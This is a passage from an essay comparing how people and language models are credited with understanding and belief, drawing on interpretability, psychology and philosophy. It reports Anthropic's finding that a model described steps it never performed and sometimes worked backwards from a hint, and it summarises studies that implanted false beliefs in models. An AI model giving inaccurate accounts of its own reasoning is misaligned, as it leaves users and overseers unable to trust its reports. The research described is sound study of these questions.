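Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations, and a is the acceleration caused by the Sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends it towards the Sun.

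With two positions, a linear probe for the force accounted for 99.9% of the variation. With 100 positions, it accounted for only about 90%, but probes for the shape of the planet's ellipse accounted for 99.8%. The short-memory model seemed to calculate forces, as Newton did, while the long-memory model fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued it, as Kepler did. The long-memory model made better long-range predictions.

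Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so they have not shown that either model uses what the probes found. The force result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a model that predicts well from two positions has to compute something close to the last term of the formula. Computing that term does not show that the model has grasped a general law. It would help to ask what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy, which is the type of question EQUATION could not answer about gravity on the Moon.

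The ellipse-fitting model still learned something true about orbits. Kepler understood much about planetary motion without knowing Newton's law, and an examiner would give a student partial credit for the same knowledge. By Woodward's criterion, the student understands the shape of orbits but not how they depend on the Sun's mass.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of how much the method matters, because psychologists have studied for decades how people do it. Most people learned to add 36 and 59 in columns. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

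Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds differently when it has to answer at once. It runs two calculations in parallel, one to estimate the size of the sum and the other to work out its last digit. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the estimate in this case is around 92 and the last digit is 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the nearest to 92 is 95.

Anthropic's researchers found that the part that combines a 6 and a 9 was also active outside this question, when the model filled in a table of astronomical observations and when it worked out the year in which a numbered volume of a journal appeared. When they replaced this part with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was using that part to add.

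The procedures people learn are not always tidy either. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many of children's seemingly careless mistakes come from consistently following a slightly wrong procedure, which they called a "bug". One child added 328 and 917 and got 1,345 instead of 1,245. The child had carried a 1 from the first column, used it in the second, and then used it again in the third. Anyone who has spotted this bug can predict what the same child will get wrong next.

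Children also switch between methods. Psychologists used to think that young children solved sums like 3 + 6 by counting on from the larger number, because this fitted their average solution times. Robert Siegler looked at individual sums in 1987 and found that children used this method only about a third of the time. At other times they remembered the answer, counted from one, broke the sum into easier ones or guessed. In 1984, Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford found that adults reject a wrong answer to a sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse, which suggests that they check whether the answer is odd or even separately from working out the sum.

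A mixture of methods therefore can't show that a model doesn't understand addition, unless we would say the same of most children and many adults. We can still use the details to predict where a person or model will fail. A child who remembers only a few answers will struggle with new sums. Claude's estimate has to be within about five of the right answer to pick out the correct number ending in 5. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to roughly one part in a billion. We should expect the model, like a person doing mental arithmetic, to fail on long numbers unless it writes out its working.

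### Explanations that don't match the method

When Anthropic asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding in columns and carrying the 1. The researchers saw no sign that it had done this. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own ways of doing them.

They found worse mismatches on harder questions. When they asked the model to include the square root of 0.64 in a calculation, it computed the intermediate steps it described, but when they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

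People also misreport how they reached a conclusion. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by thinking of a plausible cause rather than by introspecting.

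Anthropic thinks something similar happened with the sum. The wrong explanation doesn't show that the ability is missing in either case, since the model can add and the shoppers could presumably tell good stockings from bad ones. But people's reports are sometimes accurate. Siegler found that the methods children said they had used were consistent with how long they took. Someone who slowly adds two numbers in columns can usually describe the steps, because they were aware of each one.

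An examiner should therefore treat asking a candidate to explain an answer as testing a different ability from reaching it. A model or a student may give a textbook explanation of why there are two high tides a day and then use another method to answer the question about a second Moon. The explanation shows that the candidate can explain the tides, which may be part of what the examiner wants to know, but it is much weaker evidence of how the candidate reached the answer about the second Moon.

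### Unfamiliar mechanisms and patchworks

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for assuming that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution must lack generality. They think we should judge a model's method by whether it is general, not whether it is human. They also warn against building human biology into a definition. If adding meant adding with neurons, no model could ever add, but only because of how we had defined adding, so we would learn nothing about the model.

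We don't apply such a requirement to people. Most people process language mainly in the left half of the brain, but some, especially left-handers, do so mainly in the right. Nobody thinks the people in this second group understand language any less.

Critics can reply that they object to patchworks for working less well outside familiar cases, not for being unfamiliar. Beckmann and Queloz take this worry seriously, although they think models have some understanding. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some little better than memorised answers, which all contribute to the output with little central control. They report that researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but that other mechanisms, which respond to the argument's content, can override it. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument about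 apples being fruits than an equally valid one about some apples being institutions.

Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with people, who can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things. Their evidence is weak. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found in 1983 that people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% with unbelievable ones. Beckmann and Queloz quote Einstein on the aim of explaining as much as possible from as few assumptions as possible, but he was describing all of science. Comparing one model's immediate answer with that holds the model to the kind of inflated standard Buckner warned about.

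The critics are still right that if a system relies on many narrow rules, each covering only cases like those in its training, it will do worse on new ones. But a method can use memorised pieces without being narrow. Column addition works for numbers of any length, using only the 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries and still wouldn't cover 100 + 1. Both methods look up stored sums, but column addition also combines them, which lets it handle new cases.

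Researchers can sometimes separate the narrow parts of a model, which matter only for particular inputs, from the parts it uses more generally. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment that removed the narrow parts. The model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived. Someone who calls a model a patchwork should say which of its abilities depend on narrow parts, so that researchers can use new questions to test whether those abilities fail as expected.

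### Crediting people without looking inside

We credit people with understanding without examining their brains. Parents, teachers and judges did so long before anyone knew about neurons. Someone who credits a student with understanding after a conversation, but refuses to credit a model until researchers have found the right mechanism, is using two standards. Requiring evidence of the mechanism would be fair only if the requirement also applied to students, none of whom would meet it.

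Someone who thinks we must inspect a model's internals could reply, as Maudlin might, that we already know roughly what is inside a student. This is a reason to want more evidence about the model, but that evidence could come from new questions, so inspection isn't required.

We also use evidence from people's brains when we can't learn enough from their behaviour. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her house. Her brain activity was like that of healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions. We don't need a brain scan to tell whether most patients understand us, because they can answer.

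Inspection works in the same way for a model. In the earlier example, the odds that the model understood the tides were 2 to 1 after it had answered familiar questions. Suppose researchers now look for an internal representation of how the tides depend on the Moon, and test whether the model uses it. With invented numbers, they might have a 30% chance of finding one if the model understands and a 3% chance if it doesn't:

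| Result | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the model understands | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find one | 0.30 / 0.03 = 10 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| They don't | 0.70 / 0.97 ≈ 0.72 | 1.44 to 1 | 0.59 |

Finding the representation would be strong evidence in the model's favour, so failing to find it has to count against the model. For now it counts only slightly, because current methods would often miss the representation even if it were there. A failure will count for more as the methods improve.

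Current methods miss things partly because many individual neurons in a language model respond to several concepts at once. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons in words, which worked well for more than 1,000 of them but badly for the vast majority. Researchers who trace a model's calculations therefore often look for patterns of activity across many neurons, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, because a pattern is more likely than a neuron to correspond to a single concept.

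A model is easier to study when its neurons are readable, but we can't judge whether it understands anything by how readable they are. A perfectly readable neuron may be part of a crude shortcut, and a good physicist's neurons are very hard to read.

### Mechanistic criteria for people and models

Some criteria that researchers use for models would also make sense for people, even if they are harder to check in people. Beckmann and colleagues mention two that philosophers have proposed for a representation of the world. Its structure has to match the structure of what it represents, and the system has to use that match. Philosophers have suggested related criteria for beliefs. The criteria in the table apply to understanding on a model-based account.

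| Criterion | Example in a model | Example in a person |
|---|---|---|
| The information is there, and not just because it was in the input | A probe does much better on the trained taxi model than on a random network | Scans distinguish someone imagining tennis from someone imagining their house |
| Its structure matches the subject | Nearby intersections and the streets between them can be read off the taxi model | The grid-like code for birds |
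| The system uses it | Replacing Texas with California changes Austin to Sacramento | Electrical stimulation changes the face a patient sees |
| The same mechanism handles new cases | Rotation gives the right answer to sums the small model never saw | A child uses counting on to solve a new sum |
| It usually wins over shortcuts | How often the taxi model loses its place | How often someone accepts a valid argument with an absurd conclusion |

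The examples for people in the last two rows do not require a brain scanner. Brown and Burton discovered children's procedures from patterns of wrong answers, and Siegler used response times and the children's own reports. Examiners can study a model's mechanisms in the same way when its developer does not give them access to its internals.

For the tides, researchers could look for internal activity that represents the distance to the Moon, then alter it to represent half that distance while the model is answering. If the model uses the distance as a physicist would, it should answer that the tides the Moon raises are eight times as high but that there are still two a day.

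## Deciding whether a person or a model believes something

Suppose researchers halve a model's internal record of the distance to the Moon, and the model then answers that the tides are eight times as high. They have learned that the model can work out what a given distance implies, but not that it believes the Moon is that close. A physics student could do the same calculation for a Moon they know is imaginary.

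Belief needs a separate test from understanding, because a person can have either without the other. A child who trusts a teacher may believe that there are two high tides a day without understanding why. A historian may understand Galileo's theory that the Earth's motion causes the tides, and answer any question about it, without believing it. We also cannot rely on what someone says, since people lie, play roles, and write what they think the examiner wants to read.

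### Three accounts of belief

Grzankowski and colleagues take one account of belief from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this account, believing that it is raining means having an internal state that represents rain and has the right effects, such as making someone who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. This would be a brain state in a person and a pattern of internal activity in a model. What the person or model says is only evidence of such a state.

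Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something means fitting a pattern of dispositions to act, reason and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella, infer that the washing is getting wet, and feel surprised at a dry pavement. People may fit only part of the pattern. In one of his examples, a professor called Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student says something clever. He thinks it would be misleading to say simply that she believes in equal intelligence, or that she doesn't. A model that reasons and talks like a believer but feels no surprise might be another in-between case.

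For Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, belief depends on interpretation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains Dennett's "intentional stance" as treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict and explain what it does. Dennett thought that having beliefs was little more than being reliably predictable in this way. Davidson added that we can't work out what a stranger's words mean unless we assume that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Freire and colleagues warn that fluent conversation can give people a strong impression of a mind where there is none, as ELIZA did. This is not a problem for Dennett's account if we judge by how well the predictions turn out and ignore the impression.

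*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a representational account of belief like Fodor's requires an explicit internal representation, while on Dennett's account such a representation may be enough for belief but isn't necessary. Someone who refuses to credit a model with beliefs until researchers find the representation is relying on an account like Fodor's.

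### Would human beliefs meet the criteria for models?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual methods for studying people's beliefs work badly on models. To learn whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, an experimenter can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, but a model has no use for a dollar. They also thought that models did too little for their behavior to reveal much, which is less true now that many models carry out long tasks with tools.

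Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the representation should mark truths as true, at least on subjects where the model should be reliable. Otherwise, calling it a belief would not help explain the model's success. A probe can score well without detecting truth. One probe classified sentences as true or false from a model's internal activity with more than 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

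People meet this criterion on everyday matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. They often fail it on economics or medicine, but we still say they have beliefs about these subjects, even if those beliefs are false. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this by testing accuracy only on settled and fairly obvious questions.

**Coherence** means that beliefs should fit together and survive rewording. Degrees of belief should also obey the laws of probability, including this one:

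P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People break the rule that two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about discrimination, to 142 students. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

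Rewording a question can change people's answers too. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as 400 people dying, 22% did. These were choices, so the wording may have changed what people wanted rather than what they believed. But anyone who treats a model's shifting choices as evidence against its having beliefs has to treat people's shifting choices the same way.

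Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people are not perfectly coherent, and require only that a model be coherent enough that describing it as having beliefs is useful. This requirement is fair if "enough" means about as coherent as people are.

**Uniformity** requires that the same method work for reading the representation on every subject, from geography to arithmetic. There is some evidence that models lack it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative sentences. In 2008, Sam Harris and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 adults as they judged statements on subjects including mathematics, geography and religion. Whatever the subject, average activity in some of the same brain areas differed between accepting and rejecting a statement, but this is far from being able to tell what a person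 believes from a scan. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that failed it might still track what is true, but in a way that is hard for us to read.

**Use** requires the representation to guide what the model does. Suppose researchers alter a model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it resembles the state for a false sentence. If the model then advises someone to go out in the rain with a newspaper over their head, the model was probably using the original state as a belief.

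People do not always act on the beliefs they state, either. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When he later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of the 128 that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who received the couple, so this is weaker evidence about individuals than it seems. Still, someone who knew only the letters would have predicted the businesses' conduct very badly.

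Ordinary human beliefs meet the accuracy criterion on easy questions, and they meet the coherence and use criteria imperfectly. Researchers have hardly tested them for uniformity.

### Answers given in character or under pressure

A model will deny that the Earth moves if a user asks it to play Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They used probes to test whether the model came to internally represent as true the claims that each character would have accepted but that are now known to be false. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

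They also presented one of these claims as something the model had said and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. For comparison, they included a model that earlier training had made harmful across many subjects.

| What the researchers did | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
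| Trained the model on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Trained it more deeply in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Trained it in a way that made it broadly harmful | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, many about historical atrocities, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may detect how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model takes it to be true.

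The model in the first row was acting, according to all three accounts. It answered nearly all questions about its identity in character, but it rarely stood by the character's claims. The accounts lead to different conclusions about the model in the second row. It defended claims 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, so it had many of a believer's dispositions. But training moved its internal representations of those claims only about an eighth of the way from the average falsehood to the average truth.

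People also defend claims that others have falsely attributed to them. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people for their views on moral questions, then used a trick sheet to reverse two of the questions, so that each person seemed to have said the opposite. When the experimenters went back over the answers with them, 69% of the people missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued for the view they had just rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. A person or model that defends a claim once may therefore not have believed it a minute earlier.

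When a person or model gives up an answer because others disagree, it is equally hard to tell what they believe. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, people agreed with it about 37% of the time, although people who answered alone were almost never wrong. Some told Asch afterwards that they had seen the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. An examiner who suspects this can ask a person again in private, or ask a model again in a new conversation where nobody has disagreed with it.

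### Beliefs that researchers implant

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a model false beliefs. They chose 24 false claims. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and others were about earlier events that could have happened but didn't. The set also included technical claims that sounded plausible and claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance.

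They used three methods: writing the most convincing instructions they could, editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact, and training the model on a mix of documents. The mix contained 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 computer-generated documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that took the claim for granted.

To measure how deep a belief went, Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the model used it in tasks that didn't mention it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, they might ask for the code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Then they challenged the belief. They told the model that someone had trained it on a falsehood and that it should say what it actually believed, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four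 turns. Finally, they used probes to compare the claim with claims the model already believed.

Editing the network worked poorly throughout. Models given convincing instructions used the claims in their work but often abandoned them in debate. Models trained on documents usually kept the claims, and some tried to persuade their opponent. The claims they didn't keep mostly contradicted basic knowledge. Letting these models reason for longer before answering made almost no difference. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As in Juliet's case, whether we say the model believes the claim depends on which situation we look at.

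The ordinary probes alone would have been misleading. They classed most of the claims as true whether the model had learned them from documents or only from instructions, yet under pressure the model abandoned the claims it had learned only from instructions. (Sturgeon and colleagues found that instructions changed little inside the model, but their instructions told it which character to play, not what was true.) Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter probe to pick out implanted falsehoods, and it caught most of them. It missed all those about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected the style of the documents rather than disbelief.

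These beliefs can be genuine even though an experimenter planted them. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a false story about getting lost as a child and said it came from a relative. About a quarter came to remember the event at least in part, and they believed it had happened even though it hadn't.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its instructions. After training on 10,000 claims, it acted on new claims without mentioning their source 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. It was still more likely to back down under challenge than models trained on documents about the specific claim being tested. When they then rewarded it for using claims without mentioning their source, its scores mostly rose, but they warn that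 these scores are harder to trust because the training rewarded the behaviour being measured.

### Measuring how confident a model is

Beliefs come in degrees, and researchers often report that a model is, say, 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers mean this literally, since many of them want models to be honest about their own uncertainty and distinguish a model that is uncertain from one that imitates an uncertain person. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that models have degrees of confidence. Probes show that models carry information about what is true, but not that they attach a degree of confidence to it.

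They also doubt that the usual ways of measuring confidence are accurate. The simplest way is to ask the model, but its output is partly random, so it may give 75% now and 90% a moment later.

Another is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 attempts, researchers may conclude that it is 95% confident. The count depends on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. The model gives every possible next token a score x, and turns the scores into probabilities:

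pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and "yes" has a probability of 75% when the temperature, T, is 1. Its probability rises to 90% when T is 0.5 and falls to about 63% when T is 2, although nothing in the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the value from training, usually 1, and not excluding unlikely tokens. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. The two often differ in people. Someone who is 60% sure that Fincher directed the film may say "Fincher" every time.

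The third method reads the probabilities directly, by comparing all the ways of saying yes with all the ways of saying no:

confidence = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

This ignores answers such as "probably", and it isn't clear how to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 70% chance of saying "yes". Rewording the question can also change the result.

Experimenters can at least give people a reason to report their confidence accurately. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a rule that pays someone who announces a confidence of x the sum of 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true, and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If the person's real confidence is p, the payment they should expect is:

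1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

The expected payment is highest when x equals p, so overstating or understating one's confidence loses money on average. The rule encourages accurate reports only from someone who wants the money.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid relying on any single answer. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions. With a patient, for example, they might ask how probable kidney disease was, whether to order a test, and whether to accept a bet at certain odds. From some of the answers they estimated a single degree of belief, z, and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed:

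log[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = a + b × log[z / (1 − z)]

The numbers a and b belong to the question and stay the same for every patient, so z is the only information about a particular patient that the prediction uses. If a model's answers to different questions were mostly unrelated, no value of z would predict them. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. The probabilities that capable models stated when asked were also fairly good measures of z.

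This partly answers an objection that *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports from Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who worry that models' answers vary too much with the wording for the models to have stable beliefs. In these three areas, the objection has more force against weak models than against the best ones. But a simple risk calculator that turned a patient's details into a probability and compared it with a threshold would be even more predictable. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has a very simple kind of belief, so he could accept that the calculator has one too. Anyone who can't accept that has to say what belief requires besides predictability, and apply the same requirement to people.

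### Do models know or believe anything?

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject judging people and language models by one standard. They compare a language model to a map, which doesn't know the way home, and an abacus, which isn't good at arithmetic. People make and use such tools for their own purposes, and the knowledge belongs to the people. On their view, a model has no tasks of its own and does not really do anything, so it cannot know anything.

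Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction can't provide knowledge of causes, which they think people learn about by making things happen. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red lights appear on a wall can predict that green comes next. They may still not know that a traffic light outside is producing the colours, or what would change them.

Their letter is about knowledge and doesn't discuss belief. The two arguments have very different implications for belief. The person watching the wall doesn't understand the lights but certainly believes that green comes next. So even if prediction never leads to causal knowledge, it could still lead to beliefs.

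The argument about tools would rule out belief in models if only something with purposes of its own can believe. Being useful to others does not prevent something from having beliefs, because a guide dog serves its owner's purposes and still knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the dog has needs and goals of its own, which a map does not. Their argument would then depend on a claim about what sort of thing can have beliefs, and comparing models with maps does not establish that claim. Unlike a map, a model has internal states that affect what it does next, and researchers can alter such a state and predict the result.

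At the other extreme, according to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that a model that literally answers questions must have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. This may be right about answering in general, but it doesn't establish which beliefs a model has. Someone playing Aristotle also answers questions and has beliefs, but they aren't the beliefs the lines express.

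Grzankowski and colleagues defend the more modest claim that some models may have what they call "F-belief", a state that represents something as true and guides reasoning and action in the way Fodor described. Human beliefs may involve much that models lack. For instance, people tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against their beliefs, and some theorists count this discomfort as part of what belief is. But a state could be an F-belief without such features.

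One objection is that anyone can win an argument by inventing an easier kind of belief. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that Fodor's conditions pick out a real kind of mental state, which people also have, even if the conditions leave out some of what human belief involves. This is a good reply as long as defenders of models don't later claim more than the conditions support. If a model has an F-belief that the Moon causes the tides, we have reason to expect it to use that belief in its reasoning, but no reason to expect it to mind being wrong.

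### Who the believer is

If a language model has beliefs, there are several candidates for the believer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the options that the philosopher David Chalmers considers. The believer could be the model itself, but the same model may behave completely differently in different conversations. It could also be a particular piece of hardware running the model, or the model as it runs in a single conversation, on any hardware. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers to identify the believer with the whole thread, in which each model takes over from the last. *Where is the Mind?* favors the single model in a single conversation, even though this means that a user has talked to two believers when such a switch occurs.

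The believer might also be a character that the model produces. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that a model first learns to produce many characters from its training text. On this view, later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant", which has its own beliefs and values.

Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, then continued from that point several times independently and compared the beliefs they inferred. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it will sometimes be useful to distinguish what a model believes in one conversation from what it believes in general.

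We rarely have to ask whether a person is one believer or several, because a person normally has one body and one connected memory. But a person's beliefs can also be divided. The philosopher David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions. Nobody would say that there were two Lewises, partly because he could put the three beliefs together, notice the inconsistency and correct it. This usually can't happen across two conversations with the same model, because information from one isn't available in the other.

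An examiner can decide who holds a belief by checking where the model relies on it. If the model relies on a claim in almost every conversation, whatever its instructions, the examiner can attribute the belief to the model. If a user mentions that the harbour at Dover is closed today and the model plans around it, only the model in that conversation believes it. If a claim appears only in a role, we can say that the character believes it, as we say that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer, without implying that anyone really does. For example, Galileo denied that the Moon causes the tides, and a model playing him will deny it too. But if a user interrupts to ask when a real ship can leave port, and the model works out the answer from the Moon's position, then only the character denies the Moon's role.

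## Whether a body and a childhood justify a different standard

A model that works out from the Moon's position when a ship can leave port has never stood on a beach. It also had no childhood in which to watch the sea wash away a sandcastle and ask why. Many people think that one of these differences is reason enough to treat the model's answers differently from a student's. Each difference can support two arguments:

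| | Constitutive version | Evidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Understanding partly consists in a connection to things through the senses and movement | A candidate without a body is more likely to answer well without understanding, or to fail on certain questions |
| Childhood | Understanding partly consists in having found things out by exploring | A candidate that needed trillions of words to learn is probably repeating what it read |

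We can test a constitutive argument on people. If someone clearly understands a thing without the supposed requirement, then understanding doesn't require it. Anyone who makes an evidential argument should be able to say which questions the candidate will get wrong, so that an examiner can ask them.

### The symbol-grounding problem

Harnad gave the best-known argument about the senses in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese words, so the learner would never get from the words to the things they are about. Someone who already spoke English might work out the meanings, but only because their English words were already connected to things. Harnad called the question of how symbols get that connection the symbol-grounding problem.

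Harnad thought that we ground some words directly, by learning to recognise things we see, hear or touch, and build the rest out of those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise a zebra at first sight. In 2016, Harnad and colleagues calculated that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others. So even on his account, people could learn most words from other words, although a model trained only on text has not grounded that 1%.

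Harnad's constitutive argument is that without this base, none of the model's words mean anything to it. One reply is that text contains far more than definitions, and its many relations between words may fit the world in only one way. This may be true of many words, but not all. Nobody could explain in writing which side is left to a distant alien who shared no objects with us, short of asking it to do certain experiments in particle physics. Yet a model could use "left" and "right" correctly in every sentence. Text can therefore leave something out, as Harnad argues, but it does not follow that a system without it understands nothing. His argument also leaves open whether a speaker needs their own connection to things or can inherit one from other speakers.

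### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) used a story to make a similar argument. They argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning relates words to what speakers intend to communicate, and the form contains only the words. The paper followed a long online dispute over this question, and *To Dissect an Octopus* traces that dispute to a 2018 blog post.

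In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Bender and Koller predicted how it would do:

- It would manage small talk, because it has observed plenty of it.
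- It might get away with a vague compliment when the islander describes a new coconut catapult, because the islander would read a meaning into the reply.
- It would fail when an angry bear attacks and the islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon.

When tested, GPT-2 gave useless replies to the bear question and failed at simple sums such as three plus five. A current model gives sensible advice about the bear and does much harder sums, so the story has failed as a prediction about what language models would never manage.

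But this success is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because a current model has read a great deal about bears and has often learned from pictures too, while the octopus had overheard only two people. The octopus may have failed because neither of them had mentioned bears. Still, the other islander could have helped without knowing about bears, by thinking about what a heavy animal does when it meets a sharp stick. A better test would describe an invented animal and a few odd materials and ask for a defence, just as asking about a second Moon tests more than asking for the standard explanation of the tides.

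Bender and Koller could also say that even an octopus that gave perfect advice wouldn't know what "bear" means. That is a claim about what knowing a word's meaning consists in. Since no advice could refute it, GPT-2's bad advice was no evidence for it either.

### What people born blind know about appearance

According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Aristotle held that we cannot think without mental images. John Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture. We can check such claims by studying people born blind, particularly claims about colour, which only sight can detect.

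Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people who were blind from birth and two groups of sighted people. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles that were alike in shape, skin texture or colour. The researchers compared the piles made by the blind participants with those of a sighted group. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using the descriptions they gave of their piles:

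D = Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the total number of words used, n is how often people used each word, and D is the chance that two words picked at random are the same.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colour, which is the easiest part of appearance to describe. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly worked out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. This works for shape, since birds have wings, but hardly works for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

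The mistakes fit this explanation. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted participants said skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot and 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Blind participants were more likely than sighted participants to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

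Blind people know more about colour than these results suggest. In a study that the National Eye Institute (2021) summarised, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to know the colour of a particular object. But the blind participants made much the same judgements as the sighted ones about whether two bananas, or two cars, would have the same colour, and could explain why. They did so even for invented objects, whose colours they could not have heard about.

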